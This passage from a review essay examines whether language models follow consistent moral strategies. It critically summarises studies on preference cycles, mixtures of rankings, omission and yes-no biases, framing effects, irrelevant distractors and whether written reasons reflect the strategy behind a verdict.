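The respondent judges mocking the friend to be worse than tripping the colleague, and tripping the colleague to be worse than shoving the stranger, because the harms in each pair are close and trust decides. But the respondent judges shoving the stranger to be worse than mocking the friend, because those harms differ by two points. The respondent always gives the same answers and the rule predicts all of them, but the answers form a cycle and fail all three tests. Researchers who study animals' choices face the same difficulty. According to *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, cycles can occur when one test mixes different motivations.

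Wasson and colleagues write that if no ranking fits a model's choices, there is no basis for claiming that it weighs moral values. This is right if weighing means giving each wrong a fixed place on a scale of wrongness. But the model could still have a strategy, such as using different considerations for different pairs. The experiment can't settle whether such a strategy would predict the model's answers to new stories, because each block has only one story per principle.

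The study also can't show what the models would choose after reasoning, because the researchers took each choice from the first token of the model's answer. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly.

### Evidence in favour of a mixture

Chawla and colleagues found more support for mixtures. They had seven open models choose which of two people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, for every pair from a list of 50 descriptions such as a male executive or an old woman. For pairs left out of the fitting, a mixture of rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single set of scores did. They also estimated each model's effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rarely used ones. The estimates ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, but the method allowed at most five rankings and was less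 reliable in simulations with five.

The two studies define a single ranking differently. Chawla and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If $x$ reliably beats $y$ and $y$ reliably beats $z$, then $x$ must beat $z$ at least as reliably. Wasson and colleagues require only that $x$ beats $z$ at least half the time. If $x$ always beat $y$, $y$ always beat $z$, and $x$ beat $z$ half the time, that would be evidence for a single ranking in Wasson and colleagues' study but against one in Chawla and colleagues' study.

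The studies also judge mixtures differently. Wasson and colleagues test whether a mixture could have produced the probabilities to within their tolerance, while Chawla and colleagues test whether a mixture predicts better than one set of scores. Chawla and colleagues' mixtures are a special case of those Wasson and colleagues test. So if a set of probabilities truly fails the broader test, no mixture of the narrower kind could have generated it, but such a mixture could still approximate it better than one set of scores does.

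Pooling answers from four wordings and both orders may also explain some of the extra rankings in Chawla and colleagues' fitted mixtures. The choices violated the single-score model within each wording and order too, so pooling cannot be the only reason for those violations. But the violations do not show that a mixture is the right replacement, and one of the fitted rankings might partly describe what a model does under a certain wording.

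The strongest reason for caution is that the same method finds several rankings of plain facts. When the models compared the populations of American cities, four of the seven appeared to use more than two rankings. The small DeepSeek model put Denver, the 19th largest city, 3rd in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" but interpret the moral rankings as different systems of value. Their interpretation may be correct, but the statistical fit looks the same in both cases. They acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the rankings, and that noise correlated between comparisons could look like a mixture.

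An older study, Seror's *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), also found mixed evidence of consistency. Seror gave 39 models five moral statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, a model chose one package of answers from a limited menu. Seror measured how closely each model's choices fit one stable set of preferences and compared the result with 1,000 sets of random choices from the same menus. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of the random sets, while chance alone would produce about two. Those seven models' preferred answers were mostly near the middle of the scale, so a habit of choosing moderate answers could explain some of their consistency.

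### Why methods for human groups do not carry over

Psychologists can find different strategies in a group by looking at which answers go together. Suppose half the people always follow rules and the other half always compare outcomes. They judge whether Anna may break her promise to prevent a crash, and whether a man may lie to protect his neighbour from an attacker. The rule-followers answer "no" to both, and the others answer "yes" to both.

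Now suppose a language model uses the same two strategies, each half the time, and a researcher asks it both questions in 100 pairs of separate conversations. The table gives the expected results.

| | Yes to both | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, half with each strategy | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One model, separate conversations | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The people's answers are perfectly correlated because each person uses the same strategy for both dilemmas. The model draws a strategy afresh in every conversation, so its answer about Anna doesn't help predict its answer about the neighbour.

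A latent-class model of a group multiplies the probabilities of a person's answers within each strategy and then averages over the strategies. For a language model in separate conversations, the averaging comes first:

$$P(a_1, a_2) = \Big[\sum_g \pi_g\, P_g(a_1)\Big]\Big[\sum_g \pi_g\, P_g(a_2)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_g$ is how often the model uses strategy $g$, and $P_g(a_1)$ is the probability that this strategy leads to answer $a_1$. The result is the product of the two overall probabilities. It gives 25 in every cell for a model with two strategies, for a model with one strategy that is tied between the answers in both dilemmas, and for a model that flips a coin, so extra conversations cannot tell them apart. Latent-class models therefore cannot detect a mixture inside a language model from separate calls. If such an analysis finds groups, something else must have differed between the runs,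 such as the prompt or the version of the model behind the same name.

Tests that use only the choice probability for each question, such as the ranking tests, avoid this problem because they don't depend on whether the answers to two pairs came from the same run. But they can't show whether a strategy persists from one question to another, which is the most useful evidence when studying people.

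Asking both questions in one conversation brings correlations back. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) put all 57 items of a values questionnaire into a single prompt and repeated this 300 times for each of several instructions. Plain instructions did not produce a human-like population. When the prompt asked the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws, the correlations between values closely resembled those in people. The variation between simulated individuals came largely from these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a model without them mixes several value systems.

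A shared conversation also lets the model see its first answer. If it answers "yes" about Anna by chance and then tries to be consistent, it will answer "yes" about the neighbour. A hundred such conversations would give 50, 0, 0 and 50, the same counts as a group with two stable strategies. Researchers could check for this by writing the first answer themselves. If the model's second answer follows whatever they wrote, the correlation comes at least partly from the transcript and not from a strategy the model already had. They could also include a dilemma in which the rule supports "yes" and the outcomes support "no", to find out whether the model is repeating a word or applying the same principle.

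### Consequences, norms and inaction in models

The CNI model also needs only choice probabilities. It estimates how strongly consequences ($C$), norms ($N$) and a preference for inaction ($I$) affect answers. Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, applied it to three open models. They used 48 dilemmas (12 scenarios in four versions each) and asked each one ten times. The table shows their results when they told the models that nobody could observe the decision.

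| Model | $C$ | $N$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Wu and Deng conclude that norms influence all three models much more than consequences do, and that DeepSeek-R1 leans towards action while the other two lean towards inaction. The models' answers differed widely. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 58% to 67% of actions that a norm forbids, and Qwen accepted none.

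The estimates are much less precise than one would expect from 480 answers per condition. Wu and Deng set the temperature to zero, so a model asked the same question ten times will usually repeat its answer. Nearly all the acceptance rates are multiples of one twelfth, as they would be if each scenario contributed a single repeated answer. An acceptance rate of 75% then means 9 scenarios out of 12, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points rather than the 7 or 8 that Wu and Deng report. When Qwen was told that two people could observe its decision, its $N$ fell from 0.50 to 0.33, which corresponds to a change of only four answers among the 24 dilemmas where a norm requires action.

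The parameters also mean something different here, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same dilemma does not follow a norm with some probability. Qwen's $N$ of 0.50 means only that it accepted the required action in half of the cases. One fixed strategy could produce that result if it is sensitive to details the four-way design ignores.

A $C$ of zero also does not show that consequences had no effect. Better consequences raised DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of forbidden actions from 58% to 67% but lowered its acceptance of required actions from 92% to 75%. The CNI model assumes that consequences affect acceptance of both kinds of action equally, so it estimates $C$ as zero from these opposite changes. The set of dilemmas also includes the ransom scenario, which Gawronski and colleagues had already found faulty.

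In every dilemma, accepting the action meant answering "yes", so a model that tends to answer "no" to any question would have a high $I$ even if it were not reluctant to act. Since Huang found that the answer word can change models' verdicts, this is a serious alternative explanation for Qwen and Llama3.

Comparing conditions within the same model avoids some of these difficulties, because a constant leaning towards "no" affects both conditions. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge dilemmas alone and then in discussions between two or three copies of the same model. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, all six accepted the harm more readily in groups. Human groups show the same shift, which earlier research with the CNI model attributed to greater sensitivity to consequences (a higher $C$). In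 the models, Keshmirian and colleagues instead found either less sensitivity to norms or more impartiality between strangers and familiar people. The same change in verdicts can therefore accompany different patterns of answers across dilemmas, though Keshmirian and colleagues stress that they are describing outputs, not the processes that produce them.

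## Which changes in a question change a model's moral answer?

If a strategy tracks moral reasons, its answer should stay the same when a change makes no moral difference, such as swapping the order of the answers. Its answer may change when the facts change, such as how many people are at risk. Language models' answers change in both cases. In several experiments, surface cues (features that influence the answer regardless of moral content, such as an option's position) had the most effect where a model had no clear preference. This fits a model with a moral strategy whose answer can be shifted in either direction by cues. Some of the results would also fit a model that switches strategies when the wording changes, but none requires that explanation.

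### Saying "no" and doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models' moral decisions with people's in four studies (described in Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. People did not have this tendency, and wording affected them much less.

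The models still showed both biases when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways, in a study with 474 more people, and when they used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

The two biases are easy to confuse, because "no" is often the answer that leaves things as they are. Anna's case shows how to tell them apart. In the last column, she has already written to the manager and the message will go out tonight.

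| What the model favours | Should Anna warn the manager? | Should Anna stay silent? | Should Anna cancel the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the manager | Yes | No | No |
| Keeping the secret | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | No | Yes | No |
| The word "no" | No | No | No |

An experiment needs all three questions to isolate a preference for inaction. With only the first two, researchers cannot distinguish it from a preference for keeping the secret, and with only the first and third, they cannot distinguish it from a preference for the word "no".

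The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Maier concludes that training the model to be a good chatbot introduced the biases.

The base model on its own is weak evidence that chat training causes the biases, because a model that answered at random would show no bias either. Centaur is better evidence, since it also had further training and did not acquire the biases. But the comparison covers only one family of models and does not show which part of chat training was responsible. Maier adds that asking people to rate responses is not enough to detect such biases. A rater who sees one answer at a time cannot know that the model would also have said "no" to the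 opposite question.

### When doing nothing leads to the opposite outcome

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models for omission bias on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend is ready to kill it humanely if the driver says so, and the question is whether to tell him to. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" to both questions has chosen inaction each time, even though this leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it be killed in the second.

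The table shows how often some of the models answered "no" to both versions, answered "yes" to both, or chose the same outcome in both.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
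| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In all three model families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model answered "no" to both versions of a question less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash also rarely answered "no" to both, but it often answered "yes" to both, so a low rate of omission bias does not mean that a model is consistent.

Lee and colleagues count every pair of "no" answers as omission bias. But "no" means inaction in all of their questions, as it does in the first and last columns of Anna's table, so some of these answers may come from a preference for the word "no". Others may be principled, since a deontologist could hold that the driver should not have an animal killed and also has no duty to stop somebody else from killing it.

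However, the double "no" often depended on the instructions, which it should not do if it comes from a settled principle of this kind. When Lee and colleagues asked eight models to think step by step before answering, the average rate of double "no" answers fell from 30% to 14%. Consistent answers rose from 64% to 72%, but double "yes" answers also rose, from 6% to 14%. Asking the models to imagine the reverse situation first raised the double "no" rate to 57%. Asking them to state a general principle first lowered the average to 21% but raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 49% to 90%.

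The dilemmas were unusually contentious. Lee and colleagues started from Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios and had GPT-4.1 mini answer them in the role of a utilitarian, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a contractualist and a care ethicist, who gives priority to relationships and dependence. They kept a dilemma only if at least two roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On average, the eight models gave double "no" answers in 30% of these dilemmas but in only about 12% of a sample of the rejected ones. Models probably also have weaker preferences in cases that divide ethical frameworks, so a bias would more easily change their answers.

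### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive even to changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that findings about models' moral judgements from earlier studies, which had not controlled for such effects, do not hold.

A model's "yes" to "Do you approve?" is at once a word, a position in the printed list and a moral verdict. To measure these effects separately, Huang asked about the same course of action with "approve" and with "oppose", and printed "yes" first in half the questions and "no" first in the other half. A model whose preference stays the same should reverse its answer when "approve" becomes "oppose". Any failure to do so is a bias, and comparing the two printed orders separates the part that follows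 position from the part that follows the answer word.

This design still cannot separate the effect of the word "yes" from the effect of affirming what the question proposes. A tendency to affirm could cancel out a tendency to avoid the word, making the model look unbiased. Huang therefore repeated the experiment with neutral labels such as A and B, varying which label stood for which answer and which came first. Huang uses the term "verdict attachment" for the tendency to affirm that remains after balancing labels and positions.

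Every component runs from −1 to 1. Negative values mean a pull towards "no", the option printed last or the negative verdict. The table compares two models on 18 dilemmas, with reasoning switched off or set to "none".

| Component | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Total yes–no bias ("yes" printed first) | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part that follows the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part that follows the position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
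| Verdict attachment (neutral labels) | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to choose the option with the better balance of costs and benefits when "yes" stood for that option than when "no" did. Almost all of this difference disappeared with neutral labels. Luna had the largest verdict attachment of any model (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), although it would appear nearly unbiased in a test that only reversed the question. The effect recurred with other sets of labels.

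All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one component whose interval excluded zero. Huang did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons, so chance may explain some of the small components, but it cannot plausibly explain the largest ones.

To find out when these cues matter, Huang compared the yes/no answers with each model's numerical ratings of the two courses of action. Let $\theta$ be the difference between the ratings, $m$ the strength of a cue, and $s$ how gradually the answer changes as the ratings cross over. The probability of choosing the cost–benefit option is then

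$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

with a plus sign when the cue favours that option and a minus sign when it favours the other. Take $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.2$. In a tied dilemma ($\theta = 0$), the cue moves the probability between 27% and 73%. In a dilemma where the model clearly prefers one option ($\theta = 0.8$), the same cue moves it only between 95% and 99%.

A model can therefore seem robust because a test contains few dilemmas on which it is nearly undecided. Gemini 3 Flash had a small total bias, but it was nearly undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas, and the fit suggested that two cues had large effects in opposite directions. GPT-5.4-mini with no reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18, and the estimated effect of the answer word was still close to zero.

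The models also responded consistently to the content of the dilemmas. Across dilemmas, their ratings ranged from strongly favouring one course to strongly favouring the other, but they differed much less between equivalent rating questions about the same dilemma. When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words, the median correlation between those decisions and the ratings was 0.87. So the models seem to have fairly stable preferences that the cues distort. These preferences may not reflect a reasoning strategy, though, because most of the dilemmas are well known and the models may have learned answers to them in training.

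### "Should" and "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested whether models keep their verdict when a proposal contains the word "not". They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, but he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" in some runs and "He should not rob the store" in others, with 30 answers to each version. Elkins and Chun counted either agreeing with the first statement or disagreeing with the second as endorsing the robbery.

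| Models | Endorsement with "should" | Endorsement with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four models of Chinese origin | 37% | 21% |

The apparent change of mind in the first row comes from the small models rejecting most statements of either kind. They agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required could coherently reject both, but human coders found only one response among 198 that took this view.

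Elkins and Chun suggest that the small models ignore the word "not", but a habit of disagreeing would produce the same figures. Cases where a model clearly favours the act would distinguish between these explanations, because a model that ignores "not" should agree with both statements, while one that habitually disagrees should reject both.

In one such case, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models endorsed firing 100% of the time under both wordings. Elkins and Chun describe this as ignoring the negation, but under their scoring the models always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that he should not. These answers are consistent and fit neither explanation.

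The agree-or-disagree format also exaggerates how often the models support an act. Human coders judged that 39 of the 102 coded responses scored as endorsements did not endorse the act. In 25 of those 39, the explanation opposed it. The coders estimated genuine support across all models at 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", a much smaller difference than in the small models' scores. Much of the instability may therefore come from how a model turns a judgement into "agree" or "disagree". However, the models gave their decision before their explanation, so the explanation may not reveal the judgement behind the decision.

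Random sampling does not explain the instability either. Elkins and Chun tested seven models with the temperature set to zero, and the models were no less sensitive to wording.

### Stories that have nothing to do with the dilemma

Text around the question can also act as a cue. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral questions. Ten were pleasant (such as a picnic), ten neutral (such as getting ready for work) and ten unpleasant (such as noticing a foul smell). They left out events like a death in the family, which might excuse someone from a duty. They also collected 30 images, which had similar but generally weaker effects.

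The first test used the 1,367 scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues, and the analysis covered those in which one option follows a moral rule and the other breaks it. Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1 answered without reasoning first. In easy cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant story lowered Llama's average probability of following the rule by more than 30 percentage points.

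That figure compares an unpleasant story with no story. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered Llama's probability, and the largest difference between unpleasant and neutral stories in any model was just over 10 points. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding any story, not from its mood. The extra text may have made Llama's answers more random. If a model follows a rule 95% of the time and two thirds of its answers become coin flips, its rate falls to 65% without any change in its moral strategy.

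Mood had a clearer effect when the models judged other people. Shaw and colleagues asked them about 500 everyday actions. Unpleasant stories raised Qwen's average probability of answering "It's wrong" by over 15 points compared with neutral ones, but GPT-4.1 showed no significant increase. The effects were less consistent in 250 longer dilemmas from Reddit. The clearest was in Gemma, where unpleasant stories raised the probability of blaming everyone involved by 4 points compared with neutral ones.

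### Changes that may matter morally

A model also fails to track moral reasons when its answer does not respond to a relevant change, as with GPT-4o-mini's answers about paying off debts before buying food for one's children. A test that rewards only unchanging answers would give full marks to a model whose answers did not depend on the facts at all.

Models respond to the benefits, vivid descriptions of suffering and family ties that Sauter and Schirmer added to dilemmas. Whether each of these should matter is a moral question. A consequentialist would give weight to the benefit but might dismiss the vivid description, since it adds no suffering. Many people think that family members have a special claim. A shift in the answers can therefore be judged a mistake or a success only after someone has said which considerations ought to count.

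As with people's judgements, an average shift of 10 points could come from a small change in every dilemma or a complete reversal in one out of ten. Complete reversals are likely in a decisive model, one that switches abruptly from one answer to the other when its preference passes the point where the two are tied. A small change in the weight it gives one consideration can then reverse its answer.

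Decisiveness also explains why a model's choice probabilities may cluster near 0 and 1, as they did in Sauter and Schirmer's results. One decisive strategy would produce both clusters, so they don't by themselves show that the model follows rules in some dilemmas and compares outcomes in the rest. In Huang's formula, with no cue and a rating difference of 0.2 in favour of an option, a model with the lowest $s$ that Huang estimated (0.03) chooses that option 99.9% of the time, while one with the highest (0.95) chooses it 55% of the time. Across many dilemmas, some favouring each option, the more decisive model's probabilities would cluster near 0 and 1.

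If a model used each of two strategies in half its runs, and the strategies disagreed about a dilemma, the probability would instead be 50%, as in Anna's case. Clusters at the ends of the probability range are therefore evidence against an even mixture on those dilemmas, unless the two strategies agree. The model could still use different strategies for different dilemmas.

Changing the language of a question could belong on either side of the contrast. A translation may keep every stated fact and still suggest that Anna works in another country, where the laws and customs about reporting a colleague are different. A model may also interpret one language less accurately or reason differently in it. Researchers can distinguish these effects of interpretation and reasoning by varying the language of the question and the language of the reasoning trace independently. If the verdict changes with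 the language of the question, whichever language the model reasons in, the cause is probably how the model interprets the question. A verdict that changes with the language of the trace is more likely to reflect a difference in reasoning.

### Surface cue or change of strategy?

Position effects best fit the account that models respond to surface cues. A model that tends to choose the last option will favour the moral rule when the rule-following answer comes last, and the better outcome when the order is reversed. If the model were switching from rules to outcomes, its answers would shift towards better outcomes whatever the order.

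By the same reasoning, the answer word must have caused most of Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no". The bias almost vanished with neutral labels, even though those questions also used the verbs "approve" and "oppose", which might have brought different considerations into its answers.

Luna's verdict attachment fits both accounts. Luna may tend to affirm whatever a question proposes. Or the word "approve" may shift its reasoning towards benefits and "oppose" towards rules, which would produce the same answers because the questions were about the cost–benefit option. Asking whether Luna opposes the rule-following option would help separate these explanations. Luna should answer no if "oppose" shifts its reasoning towards rules, and yes if it tends to affirm what is proposed.

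Omission bias, the effects of unpleasant stories and the effects of context also fit both accounts. An unpleasant story might make a model give more weight to what is wrong with an act, or it might make the model stop comparing outcomes and apply a rule. Varying the stakes would help separate these explanations, as it would for the word "betray" in Anna's case. If the number of people at risk affected the verdicts after a neutral story but not after an unpleasant one, even when the number was very large, a small change in how the model weighs considerations could not explain the result.

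## Do models' written reasons show which strategy produced the answer?

A model's written reasons are weak evidence of which strategy produced its answer. In experiments with moral dilemmas, the reasons a model gives depend on whether it writes them before or after its verdict, and the labels researchers assign to those reasons can change even when the verdict does not. Reasoning traces seem to affect verdicts mostly in contested cases, so they may be more informative there.

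Suppose a model answers "yes" about Anna and writes that a drunk driver could kill someone. This sentence may have led the model to "yes", or it may justify a verdict the model would have given anyway. The order of the text helps to show which, because a model writes one token at a time and a sentence that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it. A sentence that comes before the verdict may or may not have influenced it.

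### Reasons before and after the verdict

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the step-by-step reasoning models gave before making a choice with the explanations they gave after making one. They used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. The groups may differ in size and in their members' age, gender, social status or fitness.

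The researchers compiled a list of 16 reasons from about 100 responses. They classified eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the people who will contribute most in future, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Flash then identified the reasons in each response. The table shows averages over all models. The larger group's score runs from 0 (never saved) to 1 (always saved).

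| | Reasons first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of reasons | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| Deontological share of reasons | 47.4% | 38.5% |
| Saving the larger group | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Reasons written before the choice were, on average, almost evenly split between deontological and consequentialist, leaning slightly towards consequentialist. Samway and colleagues conclude that these reasons tend to be deontological, but that is true only in comparison with reasons written after the choice. The researchers checked Gemini's labels against human ones only for reasons written before the choice, so the comparison depends on Gemini being equally accurate for those written afterwards.

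The difference in reasons is harder to interpret because the models also made different choices in the two conditions. A model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals will naturally give different reasons from one that saves the five. A stricter test would use only the dilemmas in which a model chose the same group in both conditions.

The labels also don't match the choices. Models that reasoned first gave more deontological reasons, yet they saved the larger group more often. "Every life has equal value" counts as deontological, but anyone who believes it has a good reason to save five people rather than one, and models that cited equality more often did save the larger group more often. Saving the doctor for the sake of her future patients counts as consequentialist, even though it means four more people die.

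Samway and colleagues found the same mismatch between reasons and choices when they compared four models before and after direct preference optimisation, a post-training method that adjusts a model towards responses people prefer. Afterwards, three of the four gave more deontological reasons, but the models tended to save the larger group more often. Anyone who inferred a change of strategy from the reasons would have wrongly predicted that the models would save the larger group less often.

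In every model, the written reasons were more consequentialist when the groups differed in size than when they were equal. Samway and colleagues see this as evidence that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation. But a single strategy of saving more people if possible, and otherwise treating everyone alike, would produce the same pattern. With equal groups, a model using this strategy couldn't justify its choice by the number of lives saved, so it would have to give a different reason.

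Across models, the frequency of each reason generally correlated more strongly with saving the larger group when models wrote their reasons before choosing. Samway and colleagues say this suggests that reasons written first are more faithful to the decision, but acknowledge that it does not establish a cause. Because the correlation compares models with one another, it cannot show that a particular reason led a particular model to its choice.

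### Do traces show deliberation across frameworks?

A trace that mentions a duty, then an outcome, then a person's character might record a model weighing them against each other. Huang and colleagues found frequent changes of framework in traces and interpret them this way. They studied 3,596 traces that GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B produced in response to scenarios from three moral benchmarks.

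The prompt required exactly four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and integrate the analysis. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five frameworks at each step. The frameworks were Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism, and contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to. The leading framework was the one with the most points.

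When Huang and colleagues averaged the scores for each step, the top framework received only 23.5 to 28.7 points, while an even split would give each framework 20. One-sided steps that favoured different frameworks could produce the same averages. But if all the points in every step went to one framework, four steps could cover at most four frameworks, and the entropy of a whole trace could not exceed $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The models averaged 1.50 to 1.52, near the maximum of $\ln 5 = 1.61$. The points in many steps must therefore have been divided among frameworks, and where the division was close, a small scoring error could change which framework scored highest.

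To see how often the leader would change by chance, suppose that each step has a random leader, and that framework $i$ leads with probability $p_i$. Then

$$P(\text{change}) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \qquad P(\text{same leader in all four steps}) = \sum_i p_i^4$$

| Leading framework | Transitions with a change | Traces with one leader throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Random among five, equally likely | 80% | 0.8% |
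| Random among three, equally likely | 67% | 3.7% |
| Random among three, with chances of 60%, 20% and 20% | 56% | 13% |
| Observed | 55–58% | 16–18% |

The leading framework changed less often than it would if it were chosen at random from three or five equally likely frameworks, so the traces have some continuity. But very little continuity is needed to explain the figures. The results would be similar if one framework tended to lead in each scenario and chance decided the rest, so a high rate of change is not evidence of deliberation.

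Utilitarianism had the highest average score at the third step in all three models, so the changes were not completely random. The prompt asked for multiple perspectives at that step, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may encourage models to compare costs and benefits. Using a second set of definitions changed the highest-scoring framework in 3 of the 12 combinations of model and step.

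Huang and colleagues also asked the scoring model whether each change of framework was logically justified, and the results conflict with their human check. The traces averaged 0.185 to 0.191 out of 1. Nearly all of this came from the 16.4% to 17.8% of traces without any change, which automatically scored 1, so the remaining traces must have averaged only about 0.01 to 0.03. Human annotators, however, endorsed the changes in 94.4% of 90 judgements. The two measures disagree too much for either to establish whether the models had reasons for changing framework.

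A separate experiment tested whether restricting which framework a model can use affects its accuracy, meaning its agreement with the benchmarks' labels. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios, with or without prescribed steps. The researchers either assigned a framework or let the model choose one.

| | Free choice of framework | Assigned framework |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
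| No prescribed steps | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that models reason best when they combine several frameworks in an organised way. Their result also has a simpler explanation. In the assigned condition, they ran each scenario under all five frameworks and reported the average accuracy, which includes results from frameworks that suit the scenario badly. A model that chose one suitable framework for each scenario and used it throughout might also do better than that average.

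The researchers persuaded models to reverse their verdicts in 88.3% of traces that changed framework at every step and 68.3% of those that never changed. Difficult scenarios might cause both the changes of framework and the weaker commitment to a verdict. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the framework scores from the internal activity of Llama and Qwen. The classifiers' predictions were 14% to 23% closer to the true scores than a baseline that always predicted the average. The activity therefore contains some information about the frameworks in the text, but this does not show that the frameworks determine the verdict.

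### Kohlberg's stages

Another way to classify reasons comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who proposed that people's moral reasoning develops through six stages. The stages concern how someone justifies a choice, so people at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models assign stages to more than 600 responses by 13 models. The table shows their results, the approximate human distribution they used for comparison, and a reason Anna might give at each stage.

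| Stage | A reason Anna might give | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding punishment | "I'll get into trouble if I stay silent." | 0% | 5% |
| 2. Self-interest | "He'll owe me a favour if I keep quiet." | 1% | 10% |
| 3. Social expectations | "A good colleague would be loyal." | 3% | 15% |
| 4. Rules and social order | "Company policy requires me to report it." | 10% | 50% |
| 5. Principles behind social rules | "Nobody could fairly expect silence when lives are at risk." | 55% | 15% |
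| 6. Universal ethical principles | "I must protect human life, whatever the rules say." | 31% | 5% |

The responses covered six dilemmas, including a trolley problem, a broken promise and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to imitate the language of mature moral reasoning, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

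They support this with a consistency coefficient above 0.90, but the version they used measures whether differences between models persist from one dilemma to another. It would be just as high if every model dropped two stages on the same dilemma. The similar averages are better evidence that the dilemmas had little effect, but even they don't show how much the reasoning varied, since most responses were near the top of the scale.

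The stages are poorly suited to identifying a strategy. "Maximise everyone's welfare" and "never violate a person's rights" are both abstract principles, so a model that always compares outcomes, one that always follows rules, and one that switches between the two could all have the same stage profile. A profile that stays the same across dilemmas also doesn't show that the model ignores their content, because a model that always reasons from principles can still apply them differently to a theft and a lie.

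Models learn from text that includes moral philosophy, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to pass through the stages of human development, which makes the comparison with people problematic. Kasat and colleagues recognise that responses at the highest stages resemble those that post-training rewards, which makes their argument partly circular. They also acknowledge that psychologists dispute Kohlberg's theory of these stages.

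Some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that Kasat and colleagues associated with Stages 3 or 4. The researchers consider this a logical inconsistency. But if people at any stage can defend either choice, actions don't belong to particular stages, and the mismatch may only reflect how the researchers classified them.

### Turning thinking mode on and off

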